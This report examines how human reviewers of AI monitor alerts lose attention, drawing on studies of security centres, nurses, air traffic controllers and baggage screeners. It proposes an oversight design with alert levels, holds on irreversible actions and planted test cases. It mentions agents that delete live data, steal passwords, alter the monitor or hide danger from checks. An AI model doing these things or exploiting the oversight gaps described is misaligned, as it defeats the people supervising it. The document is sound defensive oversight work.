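People who review AI may have one advantage over air traffic controllers. Alerts interrupt a controller who is busy with traffic, but reading alerts may be a reviewer's whole job. In the chemical plant experiments, an extra task made people ignore alarms they would otherwise have checked. Dedicated reviewers should therefore be less prone to a cry-wolf effect than engineers who get paged in the middle of other work.

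### Security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its analysts read records of events they didn't see, often can't establish what happened, and look for intruders who may be hiding. Their work is therefore closer to AI review than air traffic control is.

The best measurements come from the nine-person SOC at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts that the SOC's network monitoring tool produced between December 2020 and July 2022.

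| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is a correct alert about something the organisation has a good reason to allow or ignore. For example, outside companies testing the centre's defences set off 2.7 million alerts.

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how often analysts met a new attack, because a single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The intruder had used the captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The other 13 alerts came from two more incidents, so there were only three successful attacks in 14.4 million alerts.

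Software blocked the source of 45% of the alerts, but about 13,800 a day still needed handling, or roughly 1,500 for each member of the team. At one minute per alert, each person would have needed about 25 hours a day to read their share. Analysts with a queue this long have to leave most alerts unread however much they trust the system, so unread alerts aren't evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

Reducing false alerts wouldn't have exposed every attack. Yang and colleagues also examined 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

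It can be hard to find out what caused an alert. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain 24% of the alerts, even after working through the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts. In one case they did solve, an address that seemed to have attacked the centre on 573 separate days belonged to an undocumented scanner, which a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the shares may be quite different in a company.

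Interviews give some idea of why security analysts dismiss alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs). Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed. The interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers, which are correct alarms set off by harmless activity. This may explain why SOC staff in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues didn't consider false positives a major problem, since many of the alarms they dismissed were correct but not useful.

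The interviewees complained of loosely written detection rules, tools they couldn't adapt, and alarms with no explanation. They also often lacked context, such as whether a machine was due for replacement or someone had scheduled a scan. They tended to start an investigation with the tools they trusted most, which gives an unreliable tool less influence even when it is right.

Analysts may also dismiss alarms quickly because of how managers assess their work. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some SOCs judged analysts by the number of tickets they closed. That gives analysts a reason to close alarms quickly even if false alarms haven't made them distrust the system. A company would create the same incentive if it judged the people reviewing its AI by how many alerts they cleared each day.

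The best-known case is the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. Its detection system flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which didn't act. Staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. This is plausible, but the case, like the aviation accidents, doesn't show that earlier false alarms caused the team's failure to act.

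According to Ndichu and colleagues, the evidence that analysts make worse decisions under sustained false alerts comes mostly from analysts' own perceptions and practitioners' reports. Only a few of the 87 core studies in their survey come from production or field settings.

One field study tested working analysts on real alarms, though it didn't vary how many were false. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own security operations center (SOC). The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. Some analysts said information was missing, although they had all the tools they needed to find it.

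A correct verdict is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the case, particularly when most alerts are false. In the worked example, a reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time. A company that measured only verdict accuracy could therefore see excellent results despite a severe cry-wolf effect.

### Hospitals

Hospital staff deal with similarly poor alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and another study in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes.

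Conklin and colleagues also cite Bonafide and colleagues (2015), who linked nurses' earlier exposure to non-actionable alarms, which require no response, to slower reactions to later alarms.

This is more direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect than the SOC interviews provide. But a link between useless alarms and late responses doesn't establish that the alarms caused the delay. Alarms may come in clusters when a patient is unstable, so a nurse who has just had many of them may also have more to do. A late response also doesn't mean that the nurse ignored the alarm, since the nurse may have finished another task before going to the bedside.

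The result still matters for AI review because nurses share some of the controllers' advantages. They are trained, they often know the patient already, and they can check an alarm by going to look. If nurses slow down anyway, training and a quick check probably aren't enough to prevent slower responses when nearly all alarms are invalid. The hospital and air traffic findings are compatible, since far more of the controllers' alerts were true.

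### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer who opens every alert can still miss the dangerous ones. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. It differs from the cry-wolf effect because the person does look, but gives up sooner or wants more evidence before reporting a target.

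Signal detection theory helps explain the second of these. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and tries to make as few mistakes as possible, treating a miss and a false report as equally bad. If half of the cases are dangerous, a reviewer using the best threshold catches 93% of them. If only 1% are dangerous, the best threshold is much higher, and the reviewer catches 49%. The reviewer is just as good at telling the cases apart, but needs much stronger evidence to believe that one is dangerous.

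If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false report, the best threshold in the second case would be the same as in the first. A reviewer who raised the threshold because danger is rare would then be making a serious mistake. Reviewers who know this may still make the mistake, because after reading 200 harmless runs in a row they expect the next one to be harmless too.

Cutting the number of alerts therefore doesn't by itself keep reviewers attentive. Removing false alerts should help, because real cases become more common among the alerts that remain. Removing half of all alerts at random would save time but leave real cases just as rare. Real cases may be rare even with a very good monitor. A reviewer who gets one alert a day, of which one a month is real, has almost no workload but still finds nothing on 29 days out of 30.

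The strength of the effect is less clear for trajectories. Searching a picture takes seconds and depends mostly on noticing something, while reading a trajectory takes minutes and involves reasoning about what the agent was doing. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduces a platform for experiments on security analysts, cites research in which rare true events and frequent false alarms reduced operators' performance. It also notes that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on security analysts.

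### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

People also miss problems in an AI agent's work for reasons other than rarity. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, and the checks passed.

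The code had to pass checks before participants could move on, but the instructions stated that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. They had 71 chances to catch a silent defect, excluding one task that a participant didn't attempt, and fixed the defect in only 28 cases (39%).

They weren't idle. The table shows how far they got.

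| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss came when participants made a check that couldn't have exposed the problem, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but they first had to think that refunds might go wrong.

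Participants' confidence didn't indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference may be the time it took to fix the code.

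The closest parallel to these failures is relying too much on an alerting system's silence. The checks passed, the code looked plausible, and participants took this as evidence that nothing was wrong. A cry-wolf effect can't explain the failures because there were no false alarms, and rarity can't explain them because two-thirds of the tasks had a defect of some kind.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers interpret this as a burst of scrutiny that may fade quickly, but they call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. Their interpretation is also doubtful because participants caught about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure.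 If the extra care had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%.

The improvement between the two halves of the study is more relevant to AI monitoring. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, but they didn't check more often. This fits the idea that reviewers need to learn how their cases turned out, although practice could have produced some of the gain.

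Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

These participants were not professional reviewers, and at least one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them depending on the task. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI company's reviewers would miss a dangerous run.

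*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem in three studies of people checking a computer-using agent's steps. People who saw a detailed display of the steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make their final answers meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged such a display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would overestimate how much the display improved oversight.

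### What carries over and what is missing

The FAA team found that many useless alerts are correct, and this finding carries over well. Many alerts at the supercomputing centre also concerned something staff had already allowed for, so a more accurate detector would not have removed them.

The finding that false alerts didn't make controllers ignore true ones applies poorly to AI reviewers, so a company can't use it to justify sending them a hundred false alerts for every true one. Aviation's time limits don't apply either, because the 20 seconds a controller and pilot need to respond is unrelated to how long a reviewer needs to understand an AI's trajectory.

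It is harder to say whether AI reviewers would keep checking alerts if only 10% were true. Students in the chemical plant experiments did, but they could settle each case in seconds. The coding study suggests that even people who check an agent's work often look for the wrong thing, so a company would need to know both whether its reviewers open the evidence and whether they understand it.

No published study appears to have measured how months of mostly false alerts affect people who review AI agents. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but they were approving routine prompts rather than investigating alerts. A laboratory experiment could separate the causes, but only a field study would show what happens to people who do this work every day.

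*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a design from security research that would suit this question. It inserts synthetic attacks into the data that analysts in a security operations center see. One group of analysts works with a noisy configuration and another with a quieter one, which removes some false alerts but keeps every alert about the attack. The researchers expected the quieter configuration to help analysts identify attacks but not to affect how well they investigated them.

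An AI company could plant known dangerous runs among its reviewers' ordinary alerts in the same way. One group would get the full queue, a second would get the queue with half the false alerts removed, and a third would get a random half of the full queue. If the second group did better than the third, the share of alerts that are true would matter as well as the number of alerts. Reviewers would have to give a reason for each verdict, so the company could tell whether they had recognized a dangerous run or guessed correctly.

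In the worked example, each reviewer reads about 100 alerts a day. If each of ten reviewers received one planted run per day, the group would see 140 in 14 working days, about as many true alerts as each condition of a laboratory experiment would need. But planting that many would raise the share of real cases in the full queue from 0.9% to 1.9%, which might keep reviewers more alert. Planting one per reviewer per week would change that share less, but it would extend the study to about 14 weeks, long enough for habits to form.

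## How an AI monitor should present its warnings

To keep its reviewers responding, an AI company should send them few alerts, ask for a definite decision on each one, and keep testing whether they catch real cases. The design below puts a second automated check between the monitor and the reviewers, sorts the remaining alerts into three levels, and uses planted test cases to measure how well they respond.

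Nobody appears to have tested a complete design like this on people who review AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The table therefore labels the evidence for each recommendation as field data, laboratory data or analogy. Field data come from people doing their real jobs, though often jobs other than reviewing AI. Laboratory data come from experiments. An analogy is a practice or argument borrowed from another field, with no measurements of whether it keeps AI reviewers responding.

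| Recommendation | Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Run a second automated check on every alert | Field data | Anthropic's tests on real coding sessions |
| Give each level its own action and deadline | Analogy | Cockpit rules and air traffic incident reports |
| Keep the top level rare | Analogy | Air traffic control guidance |
| Show how likely the danger is | Laboratory data | Likelihood-alarm experiments |
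| Show severity separately from likelihood | Analogy | Air traffic control guidance |
| Name the problem in words | Laboratory data | An experiment with 77 air traffic controllers |
| Show the suspicious step, the user's request and the raw record together | Laboratory data | Studies of people checking an agent's work |
| Ask for a decision on a whole plan | Field data | Claude Code users' approvals and rejections |
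| Send one alert per incident | Field data | Alerts at a US supercomputing centre |
| Send it to someone who can act | Analogy | Air traffic control rooms |
| Let reviewers snooze an alert, and bring it back automatically | Analogy | Air traffic control |
| Hold irreversible actions until someone answers | Analogy | Unanswered alerts before aviation accidents |
| Plant test cases | Field and laboratory data | Airport baggage screening and visual search |
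| Compare review time with the complexity of the case | Laboratory data | A study of people using a coding agent |
| Re-examine some dismissed and unflagged cases | Analogy | Reviews of suppressed air traffic alerts |

### A second check before people see an alert

The monitor in the worked example raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Suppose a second automated check examines each alert using information the monitor didn't have, such as the whole trajectory and a list of authorised tests. If it passes on 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 8 true alerts and 20 false ones a day. The PPV rises from 0.9% to about 29%.

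Reviewing these 28 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about seven hours, or one person's working day. Without the second check, a reviewer who went through 28 randomly chosen alerts a day would find a real case about once every four days.

The second check wrongly dismisses about 0.9 dangerous runs a day, on top of the one the monitor misses. This is probably a good trade. A company could hire enough people to read all 1,009 alerts, but they would catch fewer dangerous runs than the single reviewer if they recognised real cases less than 90% as often in the long queue as in the short one.

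The 2% figure may be optimistic. In Anthropic's tests of its two-stage classifier, the second stage flagged about 89% of the overeager actions it received and about 5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, reviewers would get 8 true alerts and 47 false ones a day, a PPV of about 15%. Reading them would take almost 14 hours. A company should measure both rates on cases its own first check has flagged, because harmful and harmless actions are harder to tell apart in those cases than in ordinary runs.

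The result also depends on the base rate of dangerous runs. The table shows what happens if they become ten times rarer and both checks work as well as before.

| | 10 dangerous runs a day | 1 dangerous run a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts after the first check | 9 true, 1,000 false | 0.9 true, 1,000 false |
| Alerts after the second check | 8.1 true, 20 false | 0.8 true, 20 false |
| PPV | 29% | 4% |
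| Review time | 7 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Dangerous runs missed by the two checks | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The false alerts come from harmless runs, so their number hardly changes. The reviewer still has more than five hours of work a day but now finds a real case less than once a day. So a company whose agents become safer should expect its reviewers' job to become more monotonous but not much shorter.

### Three levels, each with an action and a deadline

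Reviewers should be able to tell from an alert's level what they have to do and how soon. The deadlines in this table are starting points, and a company should adjust them once it knows how long its reviewers take.

| Level | When to use it | What the reviewer must do | Deadline | If nobody answers | Snooze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent is about to do serious harm that nobody could undo | Allow the action, refuse it, or shut the agent down | 15 minutes | The action stays on hold and the monitor pages a second person | None |
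| Investigate | Someone could still prevent or limit harm by acting today | Let the agent continue, limit its access, or stop it | 1 hour | The monitor cuts the agent's access to everything outside its own workspace | Once, for 30 minutes |
| Read | Nothing urgent remains to be done, but someone should find out what happened | Record whether the danger was real, and why | End of the next working day | The alert goes to the team's manager | Until the deadline |

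An alert's level depends on what someone can still do about the problem, so an alert about a finished run can be urgent. If an agent posted a password publicly an hour ago, the alert belongs in Investigate, because someone may still be able to change the password before a stranger uses it.

A company could manage with two levels if one person already reads all 28 alerts within an hour of their arrival, because Investigate and Read can then become a single level.

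Incidents in air traffic control show why each warning level needs a required action. *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) draws guidance from 370 reports that US controllers filed with a voluntary, anonymous safety reporting system between 2015 and 2020. In one report, a runway alarm required the controller to send a landing aircraft around for another attempt. The controller let it land because the other aircraft had left the runway. The colleague who filed the report later explained that obeying the alarm was mandatory, and learned that the crew had thought it was optional.

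Ruskin and colleagues propose four priorities for air traffic signals: immediate danger, a risk that will soon need action, information that may need action, and equipment faults. The first three resemble the levels above. Equipment faults, such as a part of the monitor that stops working or gaps in its logs, should go to the engineers who maintain the monitor, because reviewers can't fix them.

They also recommend that every signal require a definite response. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin relaxed this rule in their 2025 handbook, which allows signals that need no action. The stricter rule suits AI monitoring better because a reviewer may spend 15 minutes on a trajectory, while a controller can take in a notice at a glance. Anything that needs no decision therefore belongs in a searchable log.

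Suppose that each day's 28 alerts include 1 Stop, 7 Investigate and 20 Read alerts, and that alerts are equally likely to be real at every level. Then about 2 Investigate alerts and 6 Read alerts are real each day, and a real Stop alert comes about every three and a half days. If the base rate falls tenfold, a real Stop alert comes about every five weeks, but Stop alerts still hold harmless actions about five times a week.

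One Stop a day is probably near the limit. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin argue that people are less likely to tire of the most conspicuous signal if they rarely encounter it. This is plausible, but airline pilots' weak responses to rare collision-avoidance instructions suggest that people also need practice. Reviewers should rehearse a Stop about once a month, including at night, when an on-call system is most likely to fail.

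Night cover also matters for the second level, Investigate. If agents work around the clock and reviewers work eight hours a day, about two-thirds of these alerts arrive when no reviewer is working. Cutting off an agent's outside access after an hour loses someone a little work, but if the agent keeps running, the harm could be done by morning.

### What to put in an alert

An alert should tell the reviewer in one sentence what the agent did or is about to do. The best evidence for naming the problem comes from *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016). It tested 77 Irish controllers whose system played the same four beeps for three different dangers: two aircraft on course to come too close, an aircraft too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. About half heard those beeps. The others heard a version in which a synthesised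 voice replaced the middle two beeps with a word, such as "conflict" or "altitude". Each controller looked at a radar screenshot and marked the aircraft that had caused the alert.

| Danger | Response time with beeps | Response time with words |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft too close to each other | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
| Aircraft too low | 3.71 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
| Aircraft entering restricted airspace | 3.09 seconds | 2.68 seconds |
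| Average | 3.96 seconds | 2.67 seconds |

Spoken words helped most with alerts about conflicts between aircraft. Kearney and colleagues point out that the screen already displayed the names of the other two alerts but not this one, so the spoken words told controllers something they couldn't read there. Experienced controllers gained about as much as newer ones.

The gain might be smaller in real operations, where about 92% of these alerts are for conflicts between aircraft, so a controller who hears beeps can usually guess what they mean. The controllers in the experiment also had no traffic to manage, and every alert was true, so the experiment didn't test whether worded alerts hold people's attention after months of false ones. Saving a second or two hardly matters to a reviewer who will spend 15 minutes on a case. But people reviewing an AI monitor's alerts still shouldn't have to work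 out what kind of problem they are looking for.

A more specific message might have prevented a mistake described in one of the 370 incident reports. A controller saw a low-altitude warning for an aircraft at 6,000 feet and assumed it was another of the erroneous warnings common in that airspace. The controller remembered the route's minimum altitude as 6,000 feet, but it was 6,400. The controller wrote that getting erroneous warnings "does desensitize us to those alerts". If the warning had included the aircraft's altitude and the route's minimum, the controller could have seen that the aircraft was too low.

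An alert from an AI monitor might contain:

- **Problem:** The agent is about to delete a database on a live server.
- **If real:** The company permanently loses 40,000 customer records.
- **Likelihood:** About 3 in 10 alerts like this one are real.
- **Request:** The user asked the agent to "remove the old test data".
- **Step:** The delete command, with the steps before and after it and a link to the raw record.
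- **What would settle it:** Whether this server is on the list of test servers.
- **Decision:** Allow, refuse or shut down, by 14:15.

An alert should show severity and likelihood on separate lines so that reviewers don't confuse them. The likelihood has to come from checked cases, not from the monitor's raw score.

The likelihood of a problem can also determine when to send an alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe the FAA's long-range conflict warning tool, which warns the controller 20 minutes ahead if a conflict is certain. The less likely the conflict, the longer the tool waits for better information, but it always gives at least 10 minutes' notice. An AI monitor could similarly keep watching a weakly suspicious run before deciding whether to alert a reviewer, as long as it decides before the agent reaches an irreversible step.

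Reviewers need easy access to the raw record because summaries can hide small but important errors, as happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. An agent's own summary may also be wrong, and a summary written by the second check will repeat that check's mistakes. But a link to a 400-step record is little help by itself, so the display should open at the suspicious step.

The warning includes a line on what would settle the case because people often make checks that can't expose the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues observed this and concluded that people need help recognising when their evidence can't support their conclusion. Naming a decisive check should help, though reviewers may then look at nothing else. Reviewers can be tested for this with planted cases, some of which suggest the wrong check.

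### Asking about a plan

Where possible, the reviewer should decide on a whole piece of work rather than each action, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single permission prompts. A reviewer who receives forty alerts about file deletions will learn little from each one, but can form an opinion about whether the agent should be moving the customer database at all.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest a related approach, batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all of its changes together. This suits work that the agent can prepare without applying, such as edits to a copy of the code, but the review comes too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent.

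Approving a plan also creates a risk, because the reviewer may assume that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The monitor should therefore compare the agent's later actions with the approved plan and raise a new alert if they differ in a way that matters.

### One alert per incident, sent to someone who can act

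At the US supercomputing centre, a single break-in caused nearly all the alerts about successful attacks, but an analyst needs only one alert about it. Industrial safety engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than a person can manage them, and one standard gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per case can't keep up with more than four an hour, so one misbehaving agent could easily cause a flood.

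The monitor should group alerts that share a cause, such as the same agent using the same stolen password, and add later events to the existing alert. Because grouping can hide a second incident inside the first, the monitor should alert the reviewer again if the agent reaches a new system or does something that would justify a higher alert level.

Whoever receives a warning needs the authority to stop the agent and should have no stake in letting it continue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. Under that rule, the user cannot be the only judge, but the reviewer can still ask the user a factual question, such as "Did you mean the live server?"

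### Snoozing an alert and holding an action

Some of the incident reports and interviews that Ruskin and colleagues collected describe people missing a danger because someone had silenced or suspended an alarm. Reviewers still need a way to snooze an alert, for example while they wait for the user to reply. A snoozed Investigate alert should return after 30 minutes, or sooner if the agent does something new that the monitor flags as suspicious. Until then, it should stay visible on the reviewer's screen, and the reviewer who takes over the next shift should see a list of all snoozed alerts.

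Reviewers cannot snooze stop alerts. Similarly, US air traffic controllers can suppress a conflict alert while a loss of separation is only predicted, but not after it has happened.

A company may also want standing rules that suppress some alerts, such as those about its own authorised security tests. Air traffic facilities can create areas where conflict alerts don't go off. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have caused an alert there get a full formal review, and if an alert would have been appropriate, the facility removes the suppressed area. An AI company could copy this rule, but a 20% sample would miss four wrongly suppressed alerts, on average, before catching one. The company should therefore review every suppressed alert that would otherwise have been a Stop.

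Holding an irreversible action until someone answers protects the company when a reviewer is asleep, overloaded or tired of alerts. This works only if the monitor checks the action before it happens, so a company needs a list of actions that agents can't take without this check. The list might include deleting data that has no backup, sending secrets outside the company, making payments and changing the monitor itself. A short list keeps holds rare. If an action is dangerous to interrupt, the hold has to come before its first step.

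### Planted test cases

A company can't tell from ordinary alerts whether its reviewers catch real cases, because it doesn't know which ones they missed. It can find out by planting cases with known answers. Airports have done this for many years with a system called threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the image was a test. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real threat.

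In the largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, in 2.9% of the bags they inspected. They wanted to know how many planted images it takes to measure one screener's skill, since some are much easier to spot than others. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average.

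Reliability rises with the number of tests according to a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reaching 0.8 would therefore take about 170 tests, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as sending someone for retraining.

Screeners' scores on planted cases also predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted cases measure something useful, although an earlier study cited in the same paper found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

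If an AI company plants one case among its 28 alerts each day, a single reviewer will need about five working months to see 100 planted cases. Five reviewers who share the queue would each need more than two years. A small company should therefore measure the team as a whole. If the team catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

Planted cases may also counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a T to a block of 250 helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making the target seem more common, rather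 than through the feedback that came with them.

The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that were planted. When students had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. When a fifth of the planted targets were of one kind, students improved slightly at finding that kind. Becker and colleagues also tracked eye movements and found that students looked first at the items that resembled the usual planted target, but didn't inspect more of the display.

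An AI company should plant every kind of danger that it wants reviewers to catch. If all its planted cases involve stolen passwords, reviewers may look for passwords and overlook sabotaged code. Good scores on planted cases don't show that reviewers would recognise a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody could have planted it. The company also shouldn't expect a few planted cases to help as much as the extra displays did, because those raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In the worked example, one planted case a day would raise the share of alerts worth catching from 29% to 31%, or from 4% to 8% after the tenfold fall in the base rate.

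Planted cases have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the images either contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% when the system had added the threat to a packed bag and 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray.

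People who can recognise a test may be responding to a flaw in the test rather than to the threat. The difference between bags and trays suggests that it is better to insert a dangerous step into a long, real trajectory than to write a short one from scratch. The later steps must also fit the inserted one, because an agent that steals a password and never uses it would look odd. The company should occasionally ask reviewers which cases they think were planted, because if they can tell, their scores are a poor measure of how well they detect real threats.

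Reviewers should be told that the company plants test cases, as airport screeners are, and should see the correct answer as soon as they decide on a case. The company should label planted cases in its records so that they don't inflate the positive predictive value (PPV), and make sure that a planted Stop can't shut down a real agent. It also has to collect the results. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that airports had not submitted all of their Threat Image Projection (TIP) results to the national database as required, because some software was incompatible and results weren't uploaded automatically.

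### Other signs of attention

A company should record how many alerts at each level reviewers answer before the deadline. A combined figure could hide the worst failure. If reviewers answered every Investigate and Read alert on time but no Stop alerts, their overall rate would still be 96%. For the same reason, the company should look at the slowest responses to Stop alerts as well as the typical one.

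Review time should rise with the complexity of the case. A reviewer who spends six minutes on both a 20-step run and a 400-step run probably isn't reading the second. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for this, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They have not tested these proposals. The coding study gives some support for using time, which indicated whether people had caught a defect better than confidence did.

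Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Reviewers may get faster because they have learned the job, and they may disagree less because the agents have improved. Planted cases help to show which explanation is right. If reviewers speed up but still catch as many planted cases, they have probably become more skilled. Managers should avoid turning the measures into targets. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever is measured. For example, a reviewer who has to average 15 minutes per review can leave the window open while doing something else.

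Another check is to hide the likelihood estimate in a random tenth of alerts. If reviewers reach much the same verdicts without it, they are judging the evidence, but if they catch far fewer planted cases, they have been relying on the estimate.

None of these measures covers the cases that reviewers never see. Since random samples of unflagged runs almost never reveal a rare miss, auditors should mostly read alerts that the second check dismissed. In the worked example, the second check dismisses about 980 alerts a day, of which 0.9 are real. Reading ten of them a day would take two and a half hours and find a real one about every three and a half months. That is still enough to expose a serious fault, because over 90 days the sample would contain an average of 0.8 real cases if the second check worked as planned, and about 4 if it was dismissing half of the real cases instead of a tenth.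 Auditors should also read one or two runs a day that neither check flagged.

### When to change a threshold

A bad result doesn't always mean that a threshold is wrong. The table lists what each result most likely indicates.

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss deadlines at one level for two weeks | Too many alerts for the staff | Add reviewers, or raise the threshold for that level |
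| Reviewers close planted cases without opening the record | Overload or distrust | Raise the threshold and test again |
| Reviewers read planted cases carefully but misjudge them | Poor evidence or too little training | Improve the display or the training, and leave the threshold alone |
| A 90-day sample of dismissed alerts contains three or more real cases | The second check is too strict or faulty | Repair it or lower its threshold |
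| A suppression rule hides a real case | The rule is too broad | Remove the rule |
| Real alerts become much rarer, but reviewers still catch planted cases | Less danger, or agents that have become better at hiding it | Test the monitor before changing anything |

The limit of three real cases is a compromise. A second check that worked as planned would exceed it by chance in about one 90-day period in twenty. A check that lost half of the real cases would exceed it in almost four periods in five, if the people reading the sample recognised every real case.

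Planted cases reveal only large changes in reviewers' performance. With 50 cases before a threshold change and 50 after, a company could reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to about 68%, but would often miss a fall to 80%. It should therefore act immediately on a large fall and collect more results after a small one.

A low PPV isn't enough reason to raise a threshold. After the tenfold fall in the base rate, only 4% of the alerts are real. The company could get back to 29% by making the second check stricter, but if the check's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would then pass on only about 63% of the true alerts instead of 90%. Reviewers would have about 2 alerts a day instead of 21. This would save 4.7 hours of reading a day but miss one more dangerous run about every four days, which is about 20 hours saved for each additional miss. If the company considers a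 miss worth 50 hours of a reviewer's time, it should leave the threshold where it is.

The lower threshold may lose its advantage if reviewers stop paying attention. They see about 0.8 real cases a day with the lower threshold and about 0.57 with the higher one. If they recognise real cases in the longer queue less than about 70% as often as they would in the shorter one, the lower threshold is no longer better. Planted cases can detect a fall that large.
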